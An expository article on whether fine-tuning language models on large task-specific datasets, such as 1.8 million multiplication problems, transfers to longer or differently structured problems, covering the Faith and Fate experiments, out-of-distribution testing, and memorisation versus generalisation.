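# Fine-tuning on large task-specific datasets: whether it transfers to new problems, and how to test for it

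## Fine-tuning, distributions and what counts as a new problem of the same kind

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already gone through a first, broader round of training. Developers usually fine-tune a model to make it better at one kind of task. They collect examples of the task with correct answers and adjust the model until it reproduces those answers. For some tasks, such as multiplication, a computer can generate almost unlimited examples. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with correct answers.

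A model fine-tuned on a large set of multiplication problems often scores close to 100% on new problems that resemble its training examples, but fails when the numbers are longer or the problem has a different form. It is hard to say whether such a model has learned to multiply, partly because people mean different things by "a new problem of the same kind".

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and for any sequence of tokens it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

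$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To answer "7 × 49 =", the model picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and repeats. If each digit is a separate token, the correct answer, 343, takes three steps. A neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters computes the probability of each possible next token. Training changes the parameters so that the tokens in the training text become more probable.

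Pretraining does this on a vast general collection of text and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That text almost certainly includes some arithmetic, so a model will usually know many products of small numbers before anyone fine-tunes it. The safety report uses "base model" for the model that pretraining produces. Studies of fine-tuning need a looser definition, in which the base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned in other ways.

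Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of problems with given answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as the average over the dataset of

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the target answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the $t$-th target token, given the problem and the earlier target tokens. This sum is called the negative log-likelihood of the target. Suppose the model assigns the digits of 343 the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, so the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If all three probabilities were 1, the loss would be zero. The loss does not include the problem's tokens,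 so in the textbook's example, "Square this number. 2. The result is 4.", it covers only the last sentence.

The loss depends only on those probabilities, so a model that looks up 343 in an internal table and one that works through the schoolbook method have the same loss if they give the three digits the same probabilities. During training, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the dataset and are always right, but in use the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the limits of standard SFT, along with overfitting and weak generalisation.

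*Foundations of Large Language Models* describes general fine-tuning as using tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, or fewer if the samples are good. By that standard, 1.8 million examples of a single operation is a large dataset, though it is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

The target can include working as well as the answer. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write out the intermediate steps before the answer, in what they called a scratchpad. Their example adds 29 and 57: 9 plus 7 is 16, which gives 6 and carries 1; 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 8; so the answer is 86. "Scratchpad" is the older term and usually means steps in a fixed format. The current term, "chain of thought", also covers the long, fairly free working that today's reasoning models produce. When SFT uses such targets, the loss adds up over every token of the working and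 the answer. The working is much longer, so it makes up most of what the model learns to reproduce.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards does without worked solutions. The model writes its own attempt, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open language models, in which the reward $v(x,y)$ is a fixed positive number if the answer to problem $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

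$$v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the one that training started from. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For school mathematics problems, the *Tulu 3* checker extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the known answer. A checker for multiplication could do the same, but it would then give the full reward to a response with faulty working whenever the final number was right.

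RL, like SFT, trains a model on a particular set of problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the objective as the expected reward on prompts from a training distribution. If those prompts contain only three-digit products, the model trains only on three-digit products, just as it would under SFT with the same problems.

### Training sets, test sets and distributions

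A high score on the training examples is weak evidence that a model can solve new problems, since the model may have memorised them. Researchers therefore hold some problems back as a test set, and the rule for dividing the problems is called the split. For decades the split was usually random. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, describes how researchers split a single dataset this way and treated success on the held-out part as generalisation.

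A random split can show different things depending on where the data came from. Any task with a definite rule has a problem space, which is the set of all problems the rule answers. The problem space for multiplying whole numbers is infinite. It includes 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit factors and 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit factors. A training set is a sample from the problem space, and someone has to choose how to draw it.

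Two scripts can generate the same set of multiplication problems in very different proportions. Suppose one picks each factor uniformly between 1 and 999, while the other first picks a length of one, two or three digits with equal chance and then a number of that length. Two one-digit factors turn up together about once in 12,300 problems from the first script and once in nine from the second. A model trained on the first script's output has therefore seen very few examples of a kind of problem that makes up a ninth of the second's.

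A test problem is in-distribution if it comes from the same sampling procedure as the training examples but is not one of them. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a procedure that differs in a stated way, such as the size of the numbers, how the parts combine, the sampling or the wording. The label describes the procedure more than the individual problem, since two different procedures could both produce 7 × 8.

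The word "stated" matters in that definition. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed a difference between training and test data without checking it, sometimes because the training data were not public. Pretraining adds to the difficulty. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for a model that has already processed a massive corpus. In work on fine-tuning, OOD therefore normally means "different from the fine-tuning data", which the experimenter at least controls.

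The rule that determines the answers has to stay fixed. In the notation of the 2022 review, the probability of a problem $x$ with answer $y$ splits into $p(x)$, how often the problem occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$, which answer goes with it. The tests that matter here change $p(x)$ and leave $p(y\mid x)$ alone, which statisticians call a covariate shift. Suppose a test instead presented "7 × 49" and, without warning, expected the answer in base twelve, where the same symbols multiply to 293. A model that answered 343 would not have failed to generalise in any useful sense, because the testers had changed the task. If the prompt mentioned base twelve, the test would be fair, though harder.

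Even with a fixed rule, the training examples do not determine what should happen beyond their range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the training range need not constrain behaviour elsewhere, and that OOD generalisation is possible only if some relation holds between the training range and the new one. A million products of three-digit numbers are all consistent with a function that multiplies correctly up to 999 and returns zero for anything larger. People dismiss that function because they already know what multiplication is. An OOD test checks whether the examples, together with what the model learned in pretraining, led it to the rule the testers intended.

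### Readings of "the same kind of problem"

In the narrowest sense, a new problem is one that the procedure used to sample the training set could have produced but didn't. For example, a model fine-tuned on most three-digit multiplication problems is tested on the rest. This is ordinary in-distribution testing, and most reports of near-perfect accuracy use "new" in this sense.

A second reading is that a new problem follows the same rule but is larger. Nye and colleagues trained on additions with up to eight digits and used nine- and ten-digit additions as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Success on such a test is usually called length generalisation, but "length" can mean several things, so a claim that a model handles "larger" problems needs to name the measure. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses one split by the number of tokens in the executed computation,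 not in the written expression, and another by how deeply the steps nest. In both, the training problems fall below a threshold, the OOD test problems lie above it, and held-out problems from below it serve as the in-distribution check. For multiplication, too, different measures can rank problems differently, since 1000 × 1000 has more digits than 789 × 678 but no carries.

A new problem can also be the same size as the training problems but combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose that some products in the training set carry out of the units column, such as 3 × 24 = 72, and others carry out of the tens column, such as 3 × 52 = 156, but none do both. Then 3 × 54 = 162 needs the one-digit products 3 × 4 and 3 × 5, which the model has seen, and both carries, which it has seen only separately. Solving such problems is called compositional generalisation. In *Compositionality decomposed*,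 Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) use the linguistic term systematicity and give an example from the philosophy of language, in which anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". But they note that any model that gets an unseen item right must have recombined something, so the more interesting question is whether it uses the parts and rules that people take to underlie the task.

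In the last reading, a new problem keeps the same numbers but changes the wording, as in "seven times forty-nine" or a question about 7 crates that hold 49 eggs each. *Compositionality decomposed* relates this to the principle of substitutivity, by which replacing a part with a synonym should leave the meaning of the whole unchanged. The crate question involves more than a synonym, since the model must also identify that the situation calls for multiplication. If it fails, the error may be in how it interpreted the question rather than in its arithmetic.

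Success on one of these readings does not guarantee success on another. A complete table of products up to 999 would answer every held-out three-digit problem, including those with unfamiliar combinations of carries, but would have no entry for a four-digit factor. A program that applies the schoolbook method to digits would handle numbers of any length but not a number written in words, such as "forty-nine". Trained networks may also rely on shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer on the training distribution, without carrying out the rule. Hupkes and colleagues designed their tests so that researchers can apply each one independently, which seems the right approach. A statement that a model "generalises", or that it does not, is incomplete without the kind of new problem it was tested on.

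### Transfer, retention and cross-domain gains

A good OOD score is still not evidence that the fine-tuning achieved anything, because the base model might have scored just as well. Transfer, in the sense that matters for large task-specific datasets, is a gain over the base model, caused by the fine-tuning, on OOD problems that follow the same rule:

$$\text{transfer}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{fine-tuned})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{base})$$

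Suppose a base model gets 30% of five-digit products right, and fine-tuning on shorter products brings it to 99% on held-out shorter products. If it still scores 30% on five-digit products, the fine-tuning has not transferred to them. A score of 45% would be a gain of fifteen points, and a score of 20% would mean the fine-tuning had made the model worse at five-digit products.

Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score measures the gain but doesn't show what caused it. The base model may already have produced many of the correct products, but in prose that the checker could not parse. If so, fine-tuning raises the score by teaching the model to state the number plainly, without improving its multiplication.

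Comparing a model's scores with and without fine-tuning takes little extra work when the base model is available, yet researchers often don't do it. Hupkes and colleagues remarked in 2022 that few studies made this easy comparison for models fine-tuned on one set of tasks and evaluated on another.

Retention concerns what the model could do before. A model that has spent its fine-tuning on nothing but products may get worse at translation or at summarising a letter, and in severe cases the field speaks of catastrophic forgetting. *When Domains Interact* (2026) measures the effect by training a model on one field to get $M_1$, continuing on a second field to get $M_2$, and testing both on the first:

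$$\Delta_{F1\leftarrow F2}=\mathrm{Acc}_{F1}(M_2)-\mathrm{Acc}_{F1}(M_1)$$

A negative value means the model has lost some of the first skill. A value near zero means it kept the skill, but doesn't measure whether it can now multiply longer numbers. Forgetting and transfer can also occur together.

A positive value in the same formula would be a cross-domain gain, meaning that training in one field has improved performance in another, as when practice in mathematics helps with code. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures this with an index built from relative gains. The change on each benchmark is divided by the base model's score, and the results are averaged within three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need no reasoning. This suits broad benchmarks on which the base model already has some success, but it would work poorly for long multiplication,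 where a base score near zero makes the ratio extremely large and a score of exactly zero leaves it undefined.

Much of the literature also uses "transfer" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for these cross-domain effects. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) examines whether gains from reinforcement learning reach unseen domains and reports in-distribution and OOD gains separately, but its OOD tasks come from a different subject area, with a different rule or no single rule. Better code after mathematics training is a useful result, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve a longer problem of the kind it trained on. A model could also improve at longer multiplication without getting better at code.

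With these terms defined, we can ask whether fine-tuning on a very large dataset for one task produces transfer on any but the narrowest reading of "the same kind", and what test would show that it does.

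## An experiment with 1.8 million multiplication problems

Dziri and colleagues tested whether a language model would master a task after training on nearly every small example of it. Without such training, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers. Adding a few worked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy on the three-digit problems to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero. The models may have done badly because their pretraining included too little multiplication. To test this, the team fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on as many problems as they could afford.

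Besides multiplication, the researchers used a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem. In the logic puzzle, often called Einstein's puzzle, the solver uses clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" to work out who lives in each of several houses and which sport, car or pet goes with each person. The solution is a grid of houses and attributes.

The optimisation problem gives a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and asks for the selection with the largest sum that never includes two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is 3 and 5. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards through the list. If $a_i$ is the number at position $i$ and $dp_i$ is the best sum available from that position onwards, then

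$$dp_i=\max(dp_{i+1},\;a_i+dp_{i+2},\;0)$$

because one can skip $a_i$, or take it and skip its neighbour, or take nothing at all.

### Computation graphs

To compare problems from such different tasks, Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a computation graph. Every node in the graph is a value that the algorithm handles, from the inputs to the final answer. An arrow runs from one node to another if the algorithm uses the first value to compute the second. For multiplication, the allowed operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits together. Their illustration is 7 × 49, which one can lay out like this:

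| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits of the problem |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | the last digit of 63, and the carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The depth of the graph is its highest layer number, which is 4 here. Depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. For example, you can't add the carried 6 before working out 7 × 9.

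Width is meant to capture how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. Here, it is the largest number of nodes that share the same shortest distance from an input. In this graph 3, 6 and 34 are all two steps from an input (34 by way of 28), and no distance has more than three nodes, so the width is three. *Faith and Fate* formally defines width as the most common distance itself, but the number of nodes at that distance fits the stated purpose better. A simpler measure, average parallelism, is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which gives 9/4 = 2.25. Longer factors bring more partial products and longer chains of carries, so the graph gets wider and deeper.

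A scratchpad is this graph written out as text, with each value after the values it depends on. For 35 × 90, the scratchpad first multiplies 35 by 0 digit by digit, then 35 by 9, noting each carry, and finally adds 0 and 3150. The team tried several versions, from wordy to terse, and kept the one that worked best.

### Training on every small problem

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 for each task, and separate copies again for problems with answers only and problems with scratchpads. The answer-only multiplication model trained on products of up to four digits by two and three digits by three, about 1.8 million pairs. That figure matches the number of all such products before the team set aside a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing, so the model probably trained on about 1.44 million. The dynamic-programming model had about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers,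 and the puzzle model about 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. (An appendix swaps the last two counts, but 142,000 is 80% of all the possible lists.)

Scratchpads take about 250 tokens per problem, compared with 20 for a question and answer, and OpenAI charged by the token. The team estimated that scratchpad training on the products of two three-digit numbers alone would have cost about $74,000, so they trained the scratchpad model only on products of up to three digits by two digits. A product such as 4837 × 62 was therefore out-of-distribution (OOD) for the scratchpad model, although it was in-distribution for the answer-only model.

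The answer-only model was right almost every time on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger multiplication problems. The same pattern held for the puzzle model, tested on larger grids, and the dynamic-programming model, tested on lists of six to ten numbers. The team also divided the problems by the depth or width of their graphs instead of their size, training below a limit and testing above it. Again, the models were highly accurate below the limit and failed above it.

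Scratchpads did not help the model generalize, even though they spell out the rule step by step and the same steps recur in longer problems. In-distribution accuracy was again close to perfect, but the model "fails entirely in generalizing to OOD cases", especially those with deeper or wider graphs. There was practically no transfer to these problems, because a model that scores near zero after fine-tuning cannot have gained much, whatever GPT-3 scored before.

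The team suspected that tokenisation might explain GPT-3's failure on larger numbers, since GPT-3 can combine several digits into one token. To check, they trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on about 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four digits, with one token per digit. It could not solve test problems of three digits by three digits. These problems were within its training range, so the model had failed to learn multiplication even in-distribution, and we can infer little from its failure about why GPT-3 failed on larger numbers.

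Another possibility was that training had stopped too early. Some networks begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues trained the answer-only multiplication model for 420,000 steps, about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. They trained the scratchpad model for 30,000 steps, about 40 passes, for another $40,000. Both runs continued far beyond the point where in-distribution accuracy levelled off, but neither model improved on OOD problems. A longer run might still have ended differently. The team guessed that multiplication is too hard for grokking to appear easily, and pointed out that a method needing even more training would be impractical.

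### Digits that a model can guess

The wrong answers were often partly right. A model might get the first and last digits of a product and miss the ones in between. Dziri and colleagues explained this with relative information gain, which measures how much some of the input reveals about one part of the output:

$$\mathrm{RelativeIG}(Y,X)=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of an output digit $Y$, a measure of how uncertain it is before one sees any of the problem. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the input digits $X$. If $X$ reveals nothing about $Y$, the ratio is 0, and if $X$ settles $Y$ completely, it is 1. For products of two three-digit numbers, written with six digits and a leading zero if necessary, the values are:

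| Digit of the product | Known digits of the factors | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| last | both last digits | 1.000 |
| last | one last digit | 0.223 |
| first | both first digits | 0.792 |
| first | one first digit | 0.199 |
| second | both first digits | 0.088 |
| next to last | both last digits | 0.101 |

The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, and the remaining digits only add multiples of ten. In 749 × 458 = 343,042, the final 2 comes from 9 × 8 = 72. The first digit is nearly as easy, since a number in the 700s times a number in the 400s falls between 280,000 and 399,000 and so begins with 2 or 3. The middle digits depend on many input digits and on the carries between columns, so they are hard to predict from any one pair of input digits.

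The models' partial successes matched these predictions. With or without scratchpads, the models often got the outer digits, rough size and number of trailing zeros right even when the full answer was wrong. In the dynamic-programming task, the first number in the list gives a lot of information about whether to select it (about 0.7), and models made that choice correctly more often than any other.

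This is good evidence about what the models had learned, but it comes only from their wrong answers. A model that actually multiplied would also get the last digit right, so the correct answers could have come from either source.

Later work found a partial pattern that is harder to explain by a pair of digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 products to five small models that had to answer without written steps. When Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, was wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average, which fits the idea that models estimate size separately from exact digits. But when its tens digit was wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Whether a tens digit is odd or even depends on the last two digits of both factors, so the model had apparently tracked something about the calculation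 without getting the digit itself. The Llama and Gemma models stayed at chance, so the pattern may be peculiar to the Qwen family.

### Partial computations in the training data

To study the correct answers, Dziri and colleagues checked how much of each solution had already appeared in the model's training data. They defined a node's full computation as the node together with everything that leads up to it in the computation graph. In 7 × 49, the full computation of 34 consists of the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, the carried 6, and the sum 28 + 6. The same computation occurs in 7 × 149, so training on 7 × 149 covers most of the work for 7 × 49.

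Dziri and colleagues then counted how often such pieces appeared in the training data. For both multiplication and dynamic programming, pieces of the test problems the model solved correctly appeared significantly more often than pieces of the problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model was probably matching stretches of computation from its training data, which they called linearised subgraph matching, rather than applying a general method.

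However, frequent pieces may also be easier. A factor full of zeros and ones requires few carries and few sequential steps, so a model with an imperfect but general method would also do better on it. The comparison accounted for the depth of each piece, but depth does not capture everything that makes arithmetic hard. A stronger test would change how often particular pieces appear in training while keeping the test problems the same. Dziri and colleagues did not run such a test, and they say only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct outputs.

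The role of memory may also depend on the model's size, and indirect evidence suggests that it explains less of the performance of larger models. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and finds that the small ones are clearly more accurate on products that appear in a text corpus than on those that don't. The larger ones have more trouble with carries, and their wrong answers are more often off by an exact multiple of ten, as a slip in long multiplication would produce.

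### Wrong steps and right answers

Scratchpads let the team see where a solution went wrong. Suppose a model working out 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 56. This is a local error, because the inputs are right but the step is wrong. The model then carries 5, which is a propagation error, because the step is correct but starts from a wrong value. If it then writes 28 + 5 = 34, it has made a restoration error, because 34 is the right value at that point in the solution but 28 + 5 does not equal 34.

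Dziri and colleagues sorted the nodes this way for GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and for GPT-3, fine-tuned on scratchpads. In the early layers, nearly every node was fully correct, meaning that its value, its computation and everything before it were right. The share of fully correct nodes fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and the team took this to mean that the models had memorised single steps but could not combine them.

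That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the error counts support. After one early mistake, every later step that depends on it is at best a propagation error, even if the model chains its steps well, so a long solution could contain one local error and dozens of propagation errors. A model that follows the method faithfully but makes an occasional arithmetic mistake should therefore produce an excess of propagation errors.

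*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides better evidence that chaining is the hard part, because its system takes most of the chaining away from the model. Mohsenvand fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with less than a billion parameters, on all 2,446 local steps that the system's pencil-and-paper procedures can require. At each step, the model receives only three cells of a worksheet and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these down and moves to the next three cells. The model got 12 of the 2,446 steps right before fine-tuning and all of them right afterward. The system then solved all 120 multiplication problems it was given, with numbers of up to 20 digits. Mohsenvand proved that correctness on the individual steps carries over to inputs of any length, provided that the surrounding program works correctly. GPT-3, by contrast, had to find the relevant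 digits in its own growing scratchpad.

The most quoted result in *Faith and Fate* is that when the scratchpad model got a four-digit by two-digit product right, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The model had been trained on products of up to three digits by two, so this size was new to it. Such cases suggest that the written steps did not determine the answer. Dziri and colleagues thought that the model might have recalled the product from pretraining, where complete products are more common than intermediate steps. This is plausible for 1000 × 25, but less so for 4837 × 62. Their scoring rule also counts a value as wrong if it does not appear in the reference graph, so some of these errors may have been harmless departures from the expected layout. The puzzle and dynamic-programming scratchpads also suggest that the written steps did not determine the answer,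 because restoration errors were common in them, meaning that the models often wrote down a correct value that their own working did not support.

### One old model and a limited budget

All the fine-tuning results on larger problems come from versions of GPT-3 that the team trained through OpenAI's service. They had no access to the model's internals, so they could relate its output to the preceding text but could not see which tokens it had used. They set the limits on problem size based on cost. Fine-tuning on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five digits would have cost about $12 million with answers only and $700 million with scratchpads. They also acknowledged that writing out the steps differently might have given different results.

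The evaluation also sampled the model's answers randomly instead of taking its most probable output, and used 500 test problems per task to represent the rest. Sampling answers randomly can introduce errors into a long scratchpad. It cannot have mattered much on short scratchpads, where scores were near-perfect, but it may have made the collapse on longer ones somewhat steeper.

Dziri and colleagues blamed the failure partly on the way language models produce text, one token at a time without an overall view of the problem. They also argued mathematically that small errors compound over long solutions. The experiments did not isolate the effect of token-by-token generation, because every model in the study produced text that way. They support the narrower finding that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on nearly all the small problems, with or without steps, did not teach GPT-3 to solve larger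 ones. The team invited researchers with more money to take the experiments further.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Some language models can now solve these multiplication problems, whereas GPT-4 got 4% of the four-digit ones right. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand asked ten other models "What is a × b?" for 20 pairs of numbers at each of six lengths from 2 to 20 digits. With reasoning switched on, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got all 120 products right.

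Four other open models still solved at least 19 of 20 products at ten digits, but three of them solved fewer at 15 digits, and the fourth, Mistral-Large-4, solved fewer at 20. At 20 digits, Mistral-Large-4 solved 7 of 20 products, Gemma 4 31B solved 5, and gpt-oss-120b solved 3. The models often failed because they ran out of tokens, as each reply was limited to 32,768, including reasoning. Gemma, however, mostly finished its calculations but got them wrong. The strongest models still made mistakes on sums of very long numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol missed two of 20 sums with 300-digit numbers and one of 20 with 1,000-digit numbers, and these wrong answers were finished and looked no different from its correct ones.

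Most of this ability depends on writing out the work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. In 2023, the scratchpad had made no such difference for GPT-3 on problems larger than those it had trained on.

*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal series of checks, marked all 67 models wrong on 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 in May 2025. The answer key for that product was itself wrong because the programming language had rounded it, so a model that gave the exact product would have failed. By June 2026, three newer models solved the problem in all five attempts. Because the 2025 score shows little about what the earlier models could do, comparing the two results doesn't reliably show when models improved.

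*ZebraLogic* (2025) is a standard benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. The best score on its official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, according to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). Newer models may well do better, since the leaderboard only includes models that someone has submitted.

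Small models still solve fewer puzzles as the puzzles get larger. In the tests by Skaisgiris and colleagues, the standard four-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 98% of the smallest puzzles, 6.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. They capped each output at 4,096 tokens, though, which probably cut short many solutions from the version of the model trained to reason at length. That version scored 27.5% overall, compared with 66.1% for the version trained to follow instructions.

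Changes other than size can also lower scores. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds irrelevant clues to its puzzles, and o3-mini solved 42% of those with a 4 × 5 grid. In *ZebraLogic*, the same model solved 88% of puzzles in a group of sizes that included 4 × 5. The later paper attributes the whole difference to the irrelevant clues, but in its own comparison they lowered accuracy on 4 × 5 puzzles by about 15 points, so other differences between the two sets must account for much of the gap.

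Depth remains a problem on less familiar tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes tests on synthetic circuits of adjustable depth. At the shallowest depth, two frontier models without tools solved 10 of 10 and 6 of 10 problems. On deeper circuits, accuracy without tools fell as low as 1%, while a model that could run code reached 88%.

These scores don't replicate the 2023 experiment, in which Dziri and colleagues chose GPT-3's fine-tuning data and then tested the model on larger problems with the same rule. Developers train current models on broad collections of text and problems, and, as Skaisgiris and colleagues note, reinforcement learning (RL) against automatic checkers has become a standard part of that training. Because the training may have included long products and large puzzles, a score of 120 out of 120 shows that a model can multiply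 20-digit numbers, but not whether it learned to do so from shorter ones.

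## Memorised, shortcut and generalised solutions

A network that gives the right product for 749 × 458 may have produced it in at least four ways. It may have stored the answer during training. It may have stored pieces of calculations, such as 749 × 8 = 5,992, and joined the ones that fit, as Dziri and colleagues suspected GPT-3 of doing. It may rely on a shortcut that works on every training problem, as appending zeros would if one factor were always 10, 100 or 1,000. Or it may carry out a procedure that works across the whole problem space, such as long multiplication.

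These solutions can be equally accurate on the training data, but their results differ on other data. A slightly altered training item, such as 749 × 459, is particularly useful for telling them apart because it looks almost the same as the original but has a different answer.

| What the network learned | Training item | Slightly altered training item | Fresh in-distribution item | Out-of-distribution (OOD) item |
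|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored answers | Right | Wrong, often with the old answer | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Wrong |
| Match to stored partial computations | Right | Right if the changed part also occurred in training | Right if its parts occurred in training | Right only where familiar parts are enough, so worse on deeper problems |
| Statistical shortcut | Right as often as the pattern holds | Wrong if the change affects the answer but not the pattern | Right about as often as on training items | Near chance where the pattern no longer holds |
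| Procedure for the whole problem space | Right, apart from slips | Right, apart from slips | Right, apart from slips | Right, though slips add up on long problems |

High accuracy on new problems from the training distribution rules out only memorisation, because a model that uses a shortcut can also do well on them. In SimpleLogic, a set of synthetic logic problems, those with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", so the number of rules helps predict the answer.

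Real networks do not always fit one row. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 300 million examples of an arithmetic rule. The rule takes an odd number n, replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd. Starting from 7, it gives 11, 17, 26 and then 13. The network has to output 13 directly, so it must somehow work out that the first operation applies three times and the second once.

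Accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%, depending on the number base in which the researchers wrote the numbers. A number's binary ending determines how many times each operation applies. The base-11 network, which scored 37% on fresh inputs, was nearly always right on numbers with certain endings and nearly always wrong on the others. Across the networks, over 90% of failures were correct calculations with the wrong number of repetitions. The base-11 network had learned a real procedure for a little over a third of the problem space, which can't be seen from its average score alone.

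### Memorising and generalising at once

A network can also store answers and learn a more general method at the same time. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Ann is the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says "We are of different kinds", the solution flips, and Ann is the knave and Ben the knight. Both puzzles need the same sort of reasoning, but a stored answer to one is wrong for the other.

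Xie and colleagues built a memorisation score on such changes:

$$\mathrm{LiMem}=\mathrm{Acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{CR})$$

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those it still solves after a small change. If a model solves 95 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 45 of those 95 when they are altered, its score is 0.50.

The score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A model that had memorised nothing and solved any puzzle with probability 0.7 would score about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because it would fail on some altered puzzles by chance. The evidence for memorisation is therefore a higher score on training puzzles than on fresh ones, which Xie and colleagues generally found.

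Their program generates puzzles for two to eight people, solves them, and replaces a statement or part of one so that the solution changes. It can also change only the language, for example by renaming people or reordering statements. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately for each puzzle size, with 1,000 puzzles per size (200 for two people), using either answers alone or answers with worked steps. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores were about 0.5, meaning that a model solved roughly half of these puzzles in their original form but not in an altered one.

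Changes to the logic caused more failures than most changes to the language. The exception was a language change that made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, after which accuracy fell almost to zero. The models may have kept the usual meaning of "knight", so this failure is poor evidence that they had memorised puzzles.

The same models got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on one puzzle size usually raised accuracy on other sizes, though the gains were larger on puzzles with up to six people than on the biggest ones. As Llama-3-8B trained for longer, it solved a growing share of its training puzzles in altered form, even as its memorisation score rose. Both can happen if the model solves many more training puzzles. For example, going from 30% solved with a consistency ratio of 0.2 to 95% solved with a ratio of 0.4 would raise the score from 0.24 to 0.57.

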